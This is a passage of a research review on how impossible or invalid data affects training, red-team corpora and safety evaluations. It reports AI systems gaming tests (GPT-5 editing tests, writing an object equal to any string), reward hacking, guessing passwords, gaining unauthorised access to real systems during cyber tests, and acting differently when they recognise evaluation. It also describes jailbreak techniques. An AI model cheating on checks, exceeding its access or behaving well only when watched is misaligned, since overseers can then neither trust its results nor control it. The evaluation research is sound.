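A software fault is an innocent explanation that is easy to believe for a table of hospital records. It is harder to believe in a conversation, where the assistant itself reads notes with the right dates and writes down the wrong ones. Kutasov and colleagues raise a similar concern about teaching new facts through conversations, because the model might learn that the assistant makes things up instead of learning that the facts are true. An invalid record therefore looks like the hospital's mistake when it is in the context, but like the assistant's when it is in the answer. If the reward depends on the invalid record, the assistant also has a motive for writing it.

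A model trained on impossible records will therefore most likely learn to copy them, often in response to a cue. It could plausibly become careless more generally if such records are common in the assistant's own answers. Malice seems unlikely to result from impossible dates alone, but more likely if the prompt states the rule or training rewards breaking it.

### The experiment that would decide

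A useful test would start with 6,000 valid hospital cases from one generator. A simple program would then swap the dates to make the invalid versions, so that nothing else differed. Asking a model to write the invalid cases could introduce other differences, because the habits of the model that writes the data can evidently pass to the model that learns from it. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports small sets of prompts where changing the model that wrote the answers removed blackmail and confusion about dates, but dropping the prompts did not.

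The swapped dates would go in one of three places:

- **Context.** The notes contain impossible dates, but the user asks only for the diagnosis. The correct answer is then the same in the valid and invalid versions.
- **Answer.** The notes are valid, and the target is a structured record with the dates swapped.
- **Reward.** The model writes the record itself, and the grader has a reversed comparison sign, so it pays only when the discharge comes first.

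In the reward version, a model that never swaps dates never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. A short round of fine-tuning on a few swapped records could get it to swap some dates. The comparison model would need the same fine-tuning before it trains with a correct grader.

Each version would run under three conditions: with no warning, with an accurate warning that the dates come from a faulty export, and with an irrelevant note of the same length. The irrelevant note is needed to tell whether the warning worked because of its meaning or merely because it changed the prompt. Another set of prompts could state the date rule, to test whether breaking an explicit rule does more damage.

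Swapped dates should also be compared with other kinds of data. One dataset should contain dates that are wrong but possible, such as a discharge date three days too late. If it does as much damage as the swapped dates, the problem is wrong answers in general, and impossibility adds nothing. Another should contain rare but valid cases, to test whether unusual data is enough to cause the damage. A third should contain harmful medical advice, which has misaligned other models. If that leaves the chosen model unchanged, finding no harm from swapped dates would be only weak evidence that they are safe.

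The researchers would then score domain errors, instruction-following and unrelated misconduct. Domain errors include swapped dates in new records, other impossible entries, and wrong answers to direct questions about the rule. The instruction-following tests could cover both trivial requests, such as a word limit, and real restrictions, such as an order not to change a patient's file. To test for unrelated misconduct, the researchers could use the 44 questions that Wang and colleagues used and some agentic tasks, since MacDiarmid and colleagues found misconduct in agentic tasks that chat tests missed. They should run every test in ordinary wording, in the style of the training records, with the warning, and with an instruction that means the opposite of the warning.

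Detecting rare misconduct requires many answers. If a model gives no misaligned answers to 44 questions asked 100 times each, its true rate of misaligned answers is probably below about 0.07% (3 divided by 4,400, a standard approximation for 95% confidence). This estimate assumes that the answers are independent, but repeated answers to the same question are not fully independent. Researchers also need to repeat the training. Paulo and colleagues used 12 runs for each filtering experiment, with different starting points and data orders. Their results also varied with the choice of examples, so the runs should cover several selections of hospital cases.

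In the reward version, researchers could not tell from the final scores why a habit had spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. This method might help distinguish a model that swaps dates because the grader rewards doing so from one that has become more willing to break rules in general.

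The full design combines three placements, valid and invalid dates, and three kinds of note. That makes 18 conditions, or 216 training runs at 12 runs each, before any extra comparisons. A much smaller first study could put all the faults in the answer, leave out the warnings, and compare correct dates, wrong but possible dates, impossible dates and harmful advice. These four conditions would take 48 runs, which is affordable with a small open model.

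## What do invalid entries do to red-team corpora?

Security researchers have tested whether training a classifier on impossible attacks protects it against possible ones, a question similar to the one about hospital records. Auditors have also checked the prompts and labels in several red-team corpora.

### How developers build the corpora

People wrote many of the early attacks, and Anthropic released 38,961 of them with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) automated the work. One model writes test prompts, the target model replies, and a classifier picks out the harmful replies.

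The labels can come from a person, a list of keywords, a safety classifier or another model acting as judge. These sources often differ on what counts as harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 30% did not define harm and only five developed their own definition. They then had eight automatic judges grade the same 1,040 responses from two models. A human annotator found little difference between the models, but one automatic judge rated the first more vulnerable and another rated the second more vulnerable. The second of these judges flagged 34 responses from one model that the annotator had not counted as harmful, and 32 of them appeared to be refusals.

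### Empty threats

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) found that model-written prompts tend to be repetitive, badly posed, unanswerable or not really forbidden. In one prompt, the user asks whether they have cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms. People make similar mistakes when writing prompts, and one human-written set includes requests for classified information that no model should have seen in training.

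Souly and colleagues filtered 1,311 prompts from seven older sources and kept 92 (7%). The filter removed duplicates and prompts that current models readily answered, as well as invalid prompts, so the other 93% were not necessarily invalid.

An unanswerable prompt can be realistic and break no domain rule. Worried people do ask chatbots about symptoms they haven't described, for example. But such a prompt is a poor test of whether a model will give out dangerous information, because no reply to it could contain any.

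An attack can also be empty because it produces nothing useful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested a translation-based attack in 150 cases. A judge that only searched for refusal phrases counted 144 as successes (96.0%), while a judge that also considered how specific and convincing the reply was counted four (2.7%). In 31 of the 50 responses the researchers read, the model had only translated the request back into English. If a developer built a corpus from the 144 apparent successes, at least 140 entries would fail the second judge. That judge also makes mistakes, but the translated requests are clearly not successful attacks.

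A scenario in a red-team corpus can also contradict itself. For example, it might tell an agent that it has no network access, then label the agent unsafe for emailing a file to an outsider. *ATBench* (2026) built a set of synthetic transcripts of agents at work and checked every transcript that passed its automatic filters. The check changed the verdict of safe or unsafe on five transcripts and led to 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the source of the risk. But it tested whether each transcript supported its labels, not whether its events were possible.

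Duplicates also waste effort. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that over 45% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set, were nearly identical to another prompt in the set. Both authors work for Labelbox, which sells data labelling, but Souly and colleagues had already found that 24 of the 520 prompts asked for the same kind of dangerous instructions. Human-written sets have duplicates too. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) started with 6,105 attack prompts from a public competition and had 3,748 left after removing repeats.

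### How often are the labels wrong?

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) flagged a text's label when it disagreed with the labels of the most similar texts. Across 11 datasets for training harmless models, they flagged an average of 6.16% of labels. Two Anthropic datasets had the highest rates, with 12.36% for the red-team attacks and 15.11% for a set of harmlessness preferences.

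Those two figures probably overstate the faults in the original data. The preference set records only which of two conversations is less harmful, but Zhu and colleagues labelled one conversation in each pair harmless and the other harmful, even if both were harmful. They also cut the red-team conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation, so an innocent opening, such as a request for help with an unspecified plan, could count as harmful because of what came later.

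The method also has many false alarms and misses. In a check on online comments, human annotators disagreed with the original label for 415 of 1,000 flagged comments and 189 of 1,000 unflagged ones. The method flagged only about 5% of all the comments, so these results imply that the annotators would dispute about 20% of the labels overall. Not all of those labels are plainly wrong, because people differ about what is toxic.

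More recent audits also found frequent disagreement. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training safety classifiers. They kept 72.5% of the original labels, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful, and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that auditors reversed 14.67% of labels in BeaverTails, a set of conversations. Zhu and colleagues had flagged 6.96% in the same set. The CourtGuard audit counted a label as wrong only if three people agreed, but it looked only for content that a model considered a violation despite its label. It also applied current safety policies, so some reversals may reflect a new definition of harm.

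Results also vary when dataset makers check their own data. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a collection of images, requests and responses, found 94.3% of 4,500 sampled items correct. In *ShieldCLIP* (2026), automatic labels matched the majority of three human annotators for 86% of captions and 81% of images. According to *Protect* (2025), one common cause of error is that many public safety datasets base their labels on keywords instead of context.

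### Does training on impossible attacks protect against possible ones?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier get it wrong. Developers can harden a classifier by training it on such examples. The standard method looks for model parameters θ that keep the loss L low even under the worst alteration:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

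An unrealistic attack can make any small change to an input, while a realistic attack can make only those changes that leave the input obeying the domain rules. Finding realistic changes takes longer. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports that it took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long in tests.

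The researchers compared the two kinds of attack in three domains:

- **Text.** The realistic attack replaces words with synonyms, and the unrealistic one swaps characters, which produces odd misspellings.
- **Botnet traffic.** A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, and the classifier looks for signs of one in statistics about network traffic. The rules tie these statistics together. For example, the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. Every realistic example obeyed the rules and no unrealistic one did.
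- **Malware.** The realistic attack alters real program files and checks that they still run. The unrealistic attack changes only the numbers that describe a file to the classifier, so there may be no working program that matches them.

They then attacked every classifier with realistic examples. These are the shares that each classifier got right:

| Task | No hardening | Hardened on unrealistic attacks | Hardened on realistic attacks |
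| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text: film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Text: offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Text: news | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet: Neris | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For botnets, training on impossible attacks worked as well as training on possible ones, and it reduced the classifier's performance on ordinary traffic less. For malware, the impossible attacks were almost useless. For text, where the impossible attacks were misspellings, they gave 12% to 31% of the improvement that realistic attacks gave. That comparison slightly favors realistic attacks, because the last column shows classifiers facing the same attack they had trained on. Against a different synonym attack, the misspellings gave 36% to 56% of the improvement. The text result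 is also weaker evidence about impossible data, since people do misspell words.

The formula helps to explain the differences. If S contains every realistic alteration, a classifier that withstands the worst alteration in S will also withstand the realistic ones, even if S contains impossible ones too. The botnet test was close to this case, because both attacks could move an input by the same maximum distance and the realistic one also had to obey the rules. In the text test, the misspellings left most synonyms uncovered, because swapping a character in "poorly" does not produce "faintly". In the malware test, the realistic attack moved inputs much further than the unrealistic ones did.

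Measurements by Dyrmishi and colleagues support this. The researchers compared the directions in which the two kinds of attack moved an input, using a similarity score where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average score was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets and about 0.9 for text, but only 0.39 for malware. Adding up to four times as many unrealistic examples made no real difference for text or malware.

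Three domains are too few to settle the explanation, and the experiments differed in other ways. For example, the malware classifier was a random forest, but the researchers generated one set of unrealistic examples by attacking a separate neural network. Those examples might have been weak partly because they targeted the wrong model.

In the malware test, another attack produced only examples that obeyed the researchers' rules for the numbers. Training on them left the classifier at 75.8%, slightly worse than no hardening. Obeying the rules did not make the data useful, because the rules captured only part of what makes a program work.

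In a later blog post, *2a. From Deep Generative Models (DGMs) to Constrained Deep Generative Models (C-DGMs)*, Dyrmishi calls impossible adversarial records "useless threats" and describes the group's move to generators that obey domain rules. That description makes sense when the goal is to find a model's real weaknesses, but the botnet result shows that such records can be useful in training. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a language model, training it on impossible scenarios and then attacking it with possible ones.

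### When refusal follows the wording

A model trained on a red-team corpus may learn to recognise the style of the prompts instead of the harm in them. Golchin and Wetter found that two popular sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, overuse openly incriminating language that a real attacker would avoid. Models that refused nearly all the original requests complied with most of them after that language was removed, even though their purpose was still harmful.

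Sentence structure can have a similar effect. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 synthetic examples about pairs such as Paris and France. Each subject area had its own sentence pattern, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. The largest model (13 billion parameters) scored 0.94 when a pair appeared in its usual pattern and 0.40 when it appeared in another area's pattern. When the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with antonyms, the model still scored 0.93, so its answers depended little on what the sentence meant.

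Shaib and colleagues deliberately built this link into the data, which shows that models can learn it but not how often they do. They also found signs of it in released models, and report that it can weaken refusals in two of them. A red-team corpus full of near-identical prompts could plausibly teach a similar link between a sentence pattern and refusal.

Safety classifiers can learn a shortcut even if every label is correct. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix were labeled "unharmful". Developers often get harmless responses from a safety-trained model, which refuses, and harmful ones from a model without safety training. The classifier is therefore trained on no harmful refusals, even though a model can say no and then give the information anyway.

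Predictably, adding refusal language to harmful responses caused a classifier trained on this data to change its verdict to harmless in 38% of cases, whereas adding neutral sentences did so in under 1%. Two classifiers trained on data with more varied safe responses, including 5,200 synthetic ones, changed their verdicts in about 5% of cases when refusal language was added, close to their rates with neutral sentences.

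### Refusing harmless requests

A harmless prompt labeled harmful directly trains a model to refuse something it should answer. But over-refusal also happens when the labels are correct. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each harmful training prompt and keep the rest of the wording. For example, a request about stealing documents from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally.

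The researchers then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that had no safety restrictions, using the loss

α × (loss on refusing harmful prompts) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless ones)

Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up prompts. After training only on refusals (α = 1), it refused all of them. With ordinary harmless examples added and α = 0.2, it still refused 71%.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes this kind of spread to similarity. Training that makes a model more likely to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse others that it represents similarly. During early and middle training, the probability of refusing even normal prompts reached about 10%.

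As a remedy, Xue and colleagues propose training the model to answer the cleaned-up prompts. Their Llama model refused 96% of school maths problems when trained with about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples, but only 1% when trained with 248 matched examples instead. It still refused 59% of the prompts in a harder test of harmless requests, and its compliance on one set of harmful prompts rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. Both measurements relied on searching for refusal phrases, so some of the responses counted as compliant may have contained nothing useful.

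These results suggest that correcting labels would not be enough to prevent over-refusal. A corpus also needs harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones, so that the model has to learn what separates them.

### When unrealistic attacks are still useful

The best argument for keeping some impossible prompts is that a detail can be unrealistic without affecting why the request is harmful. For example, nobody could carry out a phishing attack on the customers of a bank that doesn't exist, but a model asked to write the email has to recognise the same purpose as it would with a real bank. Invented banks could also give the corpus more variety than a short list of real ones, and make the model less likely to learn to refuse based on particular names.

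A contradiction is less useful if it distinguishes the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. If every harmful scenario in a corpus has inconsistent dates and no harmless scenario does, a model can learn to refuse whenever dates conflict. It might then comply with a harmful request whose dates are consistent and refuse a clerk who asks for help with a faulty record. Putting the same inconsistencies in harmless scenarios, with helpful answers, would remove that cue.

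Developers can also test whether unrealistic prompts help before generating many of them. Dyrmishi and colleagues concluded that if a small number of such examples bring no improvement, producing more will not help. To test this on a language model, developers could fine-tune it on a small batch of unrealistic attacks, then measure how often it refuses realistic attacks and harmless requests with similar wording.

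## What do invalid test cases do to safety evaluations?

Developers also use adversarial prompts and simulated scenarios to measure how a finished model behaves. An invalid case may cause a grader to record the wrong result. It may also contain an implausible detail that reveals to the model that it is in a test, and the model may then behave differently from how it would in real use.

### How invalid scenarios distort a score

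Suppose a safety test puts an agent through simulated office tasks and reports how often it breaks the rules. The agent misbehaves in 2% of valid scenarios. But 8% of the scenarios are invalid, and the grader records half of those as failures. The measured failure rate is

0.92 × 2% + 0.08 × 50% = 1.84% + 4% ≈ 5.8%

The measured failure rate is almost three times the true rate of 2%, and more than two-thirds of the recorded failures come from invalid scenarios. A bigger test of the same kind would not correct this error. With 10,000 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval would be narrow, from about 5.4% to 6.3%, but would still exclude the true rate.

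More generally, let i be the share of invalid scenarios, f the failure rate on valid ones, and g the share of invalid ones that the grader records as failures. Then

measured failure rate = (1 − i) · f + i · g

The measured rate of unsafe behavior is too high when the grader records such behavior more often in invalid cases than in valid ones, and too low when it records it less often. For example, suppose an agent would email a confidential file to an outsider in 20% of valid scenarios, but the simulated email tool is broken in 40% of all scenarios. If the grader looks only for files that were sent, it counts the agent as safe even when the agent tried to send the file and got an error message. It therefore records no unsafe behavior in the broken scenarios, and the measured rate is 12%.

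### What audits of benchmarks have found

Published benchmarks contain errors in both directions. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a sound test of an agent. A task is valid if all agents with the ability being tested, and no others, can complete it. An outcome is valid if a positive result means that the agent really succeeded.

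τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, shows how a test can fail the first condition. Some of its tasks are impossible on purpose, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and decline. But an agent that returned only empty responses also passed these tasks. It scored 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o, without knowing anything about airline tickets. A safety test that counts only bad actions has the same weakness, because an agent that does nothing will get a perfect score.

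Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in how they judged outcomes, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. Other flaws lower scores. In WebArena, limits on how often agents could contact the simulated websites stopped some from finishing. In a test of dangerous abilities such as hacking, a score that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because it can make a dangerous model look safe to release.

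The resulting checklist has 30 checks on validity and 13 on reporting. One is to write a program that solves each task, which proves that the task is solvable. Another is to look for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on hard tasks, those may have a shortcut. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws, reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

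Some flaws appear only when an agent attempts the task. In July 2026, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues published *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, in which two language models searched records of agents at work for four kinds of flaw. People then checked a sample of the transcripts. The table shows what share of the flawed transcripts each model found, and what share of its flags were correct:

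| Flaw | Usual effect on score | GPT-5.4: found | GPT-5.4: flags correct | Sonnet 4.6: found | Sonnet 4.6: flags correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent can see the answer | Too high | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| Answer is easy to guess | Too high | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| A tool fails | Too low | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |
| Answer format is unclear | Too low | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |

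The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, ranged from 0.14 to 0.74. The figures for tool failure are especially uncertain because they rest on only ten confirmed cases. The human reviewers could also see the models' verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree.

The search did find real faults. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce published research. One of its tasks tells the agent to run three programs and report the labels on the final graph, but the labels also appear in the code that draws it, and GPT-5.4 copied them from there without running the programs. Other CORE-Bench tasks reject "light blue" when the stored answer is "blue". In SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing software bugs, some agents found the human-written fix in the project's history and copied it.

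But both models also raised many false alarms. They flagged almost every CVE-Bench transcript for access to hidden information, although finding hidden information is part of the task. A person therefore has to check the flags. Mohl and colleagues calculated how many transcripts a reviewer needs to read to rule out a high rate of flaws. If 5% of transcripts are flawed and a human reviewer notices 80% of those, the chance of finding none among 75 transcripts is

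(1 − 0.05 × 0.8)⁷⁵ ≈ 5%

A model that detects only half of the flawed transcripts must review about 120 transcripts to give the same assurance. It also can't detect flaws that leave no trace in the transcript, which include many faults in the scoring program.

Other tools look for those faults in the benchmark's own files. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), Tu, Wang and colleagues had language models compare the instructions, reference solutions and scoring programs with one another. Auditing 50 bioinformatics tasks this way cost less than $15. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar tool. Mohl and colleagues report that its makers ran it on 168 benchmarks and found more major issues when it could also read transcripts.

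These audits mostly concern what agents can do. There seems to be no comparable count of self-contradictory scenarios in misconduct tests, so the 8% in the opening example is an assumption.

### How well do models recognise tests?

An invalid scenario can affect a model's behaviour even when the grader handles it correctly. If two simulated tools report different dates for the same meeting, the model may conclude that neither tool is real. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness, which Needham and colleagues reported in language models in 2025.

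Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six open models for signs that they can tell when they are being evaluated. They compared each model's internal activity after prompts such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", and used the difference as a direction for scoring other prompts. At each model's best layer, this score separated real user conversations from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7. But benchmark questions differ from ordinary conversation in many ways, so the score may partly reflect the style of the text.

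The models rarely mentioned being tested. A judge found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the internal score poorly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention it. A test that checks only for statements such as "this looks like an evaluation" will therefore miss a lot of possible awareness. In two models whose developers had released several stages of training, the internal distinction was present before fine-tuning and became clearer after its first round.

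Anthropic's system cards report both kinds of evidence. The Claude Sonnet 5 card reports much more spoken awareness of being tested than in earlier models. For the September 2026 system card, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In one audit, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 spent months of simulated time talking to a user who had come to depend on it. The model behaved well and nobody had mentioned a grader, but the translations included "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated".

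A similar method gave higher figures for the next model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means the internal evidence connects the awareness to a particular choice the model made. cheema objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

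### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it takes a situation to be real and in 2% when it recognises a test. The measured rate is 6.8% if it recognises 40% of the test scenarios and 2.8% if it recognises 90%. But if it misbehaves in 10% of cases either way, the measured rate is 10% however many tests it recognises. So the fact that a model recognises most tests doesn't by itself show that a result is wrong.

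One way to measure the effect is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice used a task that tempts a model to cheat and added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that two successive models can react very differently to the same cue.

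*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness from simulation awareness. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better than usual, but one that only concludes that its surroundings are simulated may behave worse, because it expects no real harm. In more than half of the runs, most of the models in that investigation considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated.

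The second error can have consequences outside the test. Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. If models often encounter unconvincing simulations, they may become more likely to mistake a strange but real situation for a simulation. This is conjecture, since the incidents don't show where the tendency came from.

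An invalid scenario can also change a model's behaviour by confusing it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fragility, where unusual input confuses a model, from strategic dependence, where the model pursues different aims inside and outside a test. The two look the same during the test. For example, an agent that does nothing after reading two contradictory instructions may be confused, or it may be behaving well only because it is being tested, and the transcript may not show which.

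### Making scenarios more realistic

Anthropic has tried to remove cues from Petri, an open-source tool it has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model plays the users and software around the model being tested, and another judges the result. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes cues that come from the task from those that come from the environment. A task may need an unusual element, such as access to secret information or conflicting goals, to tempt the model to misbehave. Inconsistent tool responses and implausible users are part of the environment and can usually be removed without changing the test's purpose.

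Anthropic rewrote the scenario instructions and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back for revision before the tested model sees them. On Claude models, stated awareness of being tested fell by a median of 21.7% with the new instructions alone, 37.2% with the classifier alone and 47.3% with both.

In the more realistic scenarios, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because the opportunities to misbehave came later and among more mundane material, and some models missed them. A lower misconduct rate after such a change may therefore mean only that fewer models noticed the opportunity. To distinguish missed opportunities from declined ones, a grader would need to record whether the model noticed the opportunity as well as whether it took it.

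Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program later gave Petri system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. To measure realism, they showed a judge an audit and a real transcript and asked which was real. If the judge could not tell them apart, it would pick the audit 50% of the time. It picked the audit 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6% before the change, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Perhaps realism matters little for that behaviour, or the audits were still too easy to recognise.

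Researchers can also test which part of a scenario reveals to a model that it is being evaluated. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) takes records of real coding work inside the UK AI Security Institute and asks models to tell them apart from test scenarios about sabotaging research. It treats the realism of the task and the environment as separate factors, which is useful because fixing a contradictory file system will not help if the task itself reveals the test.

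Human ratings are a weaker check, because a scenario that convinces a person may still contain something that a model recognises. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), 100 people gave 100 machine-generated scenarios an average of 4.10 out of 5 for realism. Edge cases scored lower for plausibility, so removing the least plausible scenarios would discard some that a safety test needs.

Realism is also a problem in large audits. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions to assess Mythos 5.1, many of them in working software environments rather than simulated ones. The September system card still lists unrealistic scenarios and flaws in those environments among the audit's limitations.

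### Tests that are impossible on purpose

Some researchers use contradictions deliberately. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the automatic tests in programming tasks so that no correct program can pass. For instance, if the instructions require a function to return 4, the altered test checks for 5. A second version keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it. The agent's instructions say to follow the written specification and leave the tests alone, so a pass indicates that the agent broke at least one of those rules, and the pass rate measures how often it cheats.

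On tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tests with one altered value and 54% of those with a direct contradiction. Some agents edited the tests, while others used less obvious methods. For example, when one test required a single value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrote an object that counted as equal to any string.

The contradictions are believable because real programmers write faulty tests too. How often the agent cheated depended heavily on what it was told or allowed to do about them. On a set of shorter programming problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under one prompt and 1% under a stricter one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, it cheated 54% of the time even with strict instructions. When it could also end the session by asking for human help, the rate fell to 9%. The same option made much less difference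 to Claude Opus 4.1.

A test that gives a model nobody to ask may overstate how often the model would cheat in a workplace where it can ask somebody. It is still a fair test of what the model does when nobody is available.

Tests designed to be impossible to pass can still turn out to be passable. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests, and the researchers checked those for SWE-bench by running the original correct solution and an empty solution against them. At least one of the two solutions passed in 8.8% of the tasks with a single altered value and 3.4% of the tasks with contradictory tests, so the researchers removed those tasks. Otherwise, the benchmark could have counted an honest solution as cheating. They could not run this check on the shorter problems, which had no standard solutions.

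ImpossibleBench and τ-bench both contain impossible tasks. Doing nothing is enough to pass them in τ-bench, but passing them in ImpossibleBench requires a program that satisfies a test contradicting the instructions. An impossible task is informative only if the researchers know it is impossible and the grader can tell an honest response from inaction.

### How a flawed evaluation affects the next model

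Developers often use evaluation scores to choose between datasets or between checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Suppose 8% of the scenarios are again invalid. Checkpoint A misbehaves in 1% of valid scenarios and usually reports contradictions, but the grader expects a completed task and marks it down in 60% of the invalid ones. Checkpoint B misbehaves in 3% of valid scenarios and usually plays along with contradictions, so the grader marks it down in only 10% of the invalid ones. The measured failure rates are

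A: 0.92 × 1% + 0.08 × 60% ≈ 5.7%

B: 0.92 × 3% + 0.08 × 10% ≈ 3.6%

The developer would choose B, which misbehaves three times as often in valid scenarios and is more likely to ignore a contradiction. If B then writes training data for a successor, the successor may learn to ignore contradictions too.

The effect is more direct when the flawed score is the reward. While training Mythos 5.1 to use graphical software, Anthropic found tasks that opened on a login screen without giving the model a password. These tasks rewarded it for guessing common passwords or creating new access keys. In a later test on other software, Mythos 5.1 tried to guess login details in every run, and in about 20% of runs it went further. Every other released Claude model in the test also guessed every time, so the result doesn't show how much these tasks contributed.

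Anthropic then audited all of its training environments for this kind of work and found that about half either rewarded hacking or left an easy way to do it. It had tested new environments before using them, but with older models that were not capable enough to find some of the hacks. An environment that passes with one generation of models may need retesting with the next.

Choosing checkpoints by how rarely their outputs mention being tested carries a similar risk. Heidari and colleagues found only a weak connection between models' internal representations and their outputs, so a developer could select a model that recognises tests as often as before but mentions them less.

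Studies of bad training data can have this problem too, because researchers often score their fine-tuned models on invented questions and scenarios. Comparing each model with a control on the same questions removes some of the distortion, but not if training changes how the model interprets the test. For example, Dubiński and colleagues found that misconduct appeared mainly when a prompt resembled the training data. Such a model may look worse on synthetic questions than it is with real users.

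Mohl and colleagues avoided part of the problem by developing their detectors with artificial flaws but scoring them only on naturally occurring ones. This made the study harder to run because they wanted about 100 confirmed cases per detector, which would mean reading roughly 1,000 transcripts if 10% were flawed. Even after concentrating on transcripts the models had flagged, they confirmed only 10 to 62 cases of each type of flaw.

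## How does constraint-aware generation work, and what does it cost?

Developers can build domain rules into generation so that invalid records never reach the dataset. For tables, they usually move each invalid value to a nearby valid one. For text, they usually block every token that would make the output invalid. Both methods can eliminate violations of the stated rules, but they also change the data in ways that the violation rate doesn't measure.

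### The constraint layer

Stoian and colleagues found high violation rates in all five of their generators and then designed a "constraint layer" that corrects each generated record one column at a time. The layer handles linear inequalities between numerical columns. In their example, x₁ must be at least x₂, and x₂ must be greater than 5. If the generator produces x₁ = 7 and x₂ = 3, the layer has to raise x₂ above 5.

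1. The user chooses an order for the columns, here x₁ and then x₂.
2. The layer works out what the rules imply for x₁ alone. Since x₁ is at least x₂ and x₂ is above 5, x₁ must be above 5 too.
3. It corrects x₁. The value 7 is already above 5, so it stays.
4. It corrects x₂, which must now be above 5 and no more than 7. The nearest allowed value to 3 is just above 5. With a step of 0.1, the record becomes (7, 5.1).

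Step 2 prevents the layer from setting x₁ to a value that leaves no valid x₂. If the generator produced (3, 3) and the layer left x₁ at 3, x₂ would have to be both above 5 and at most 3, which is impossible. Because the layer requires x₁ to be above 5, it changes the record to (5.1, 5.1).

With more columns, the layer starts from the last one and removes it from the rules. It pairs each rule that limits the column from below with each rule that limits it from above, then combines the two so that the column cancels out. It repeats this until it has a set of bounds for every column. The correction itself is simple:

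corrected xᵢ = min(max(xᵢ, lower bound), upper bound)

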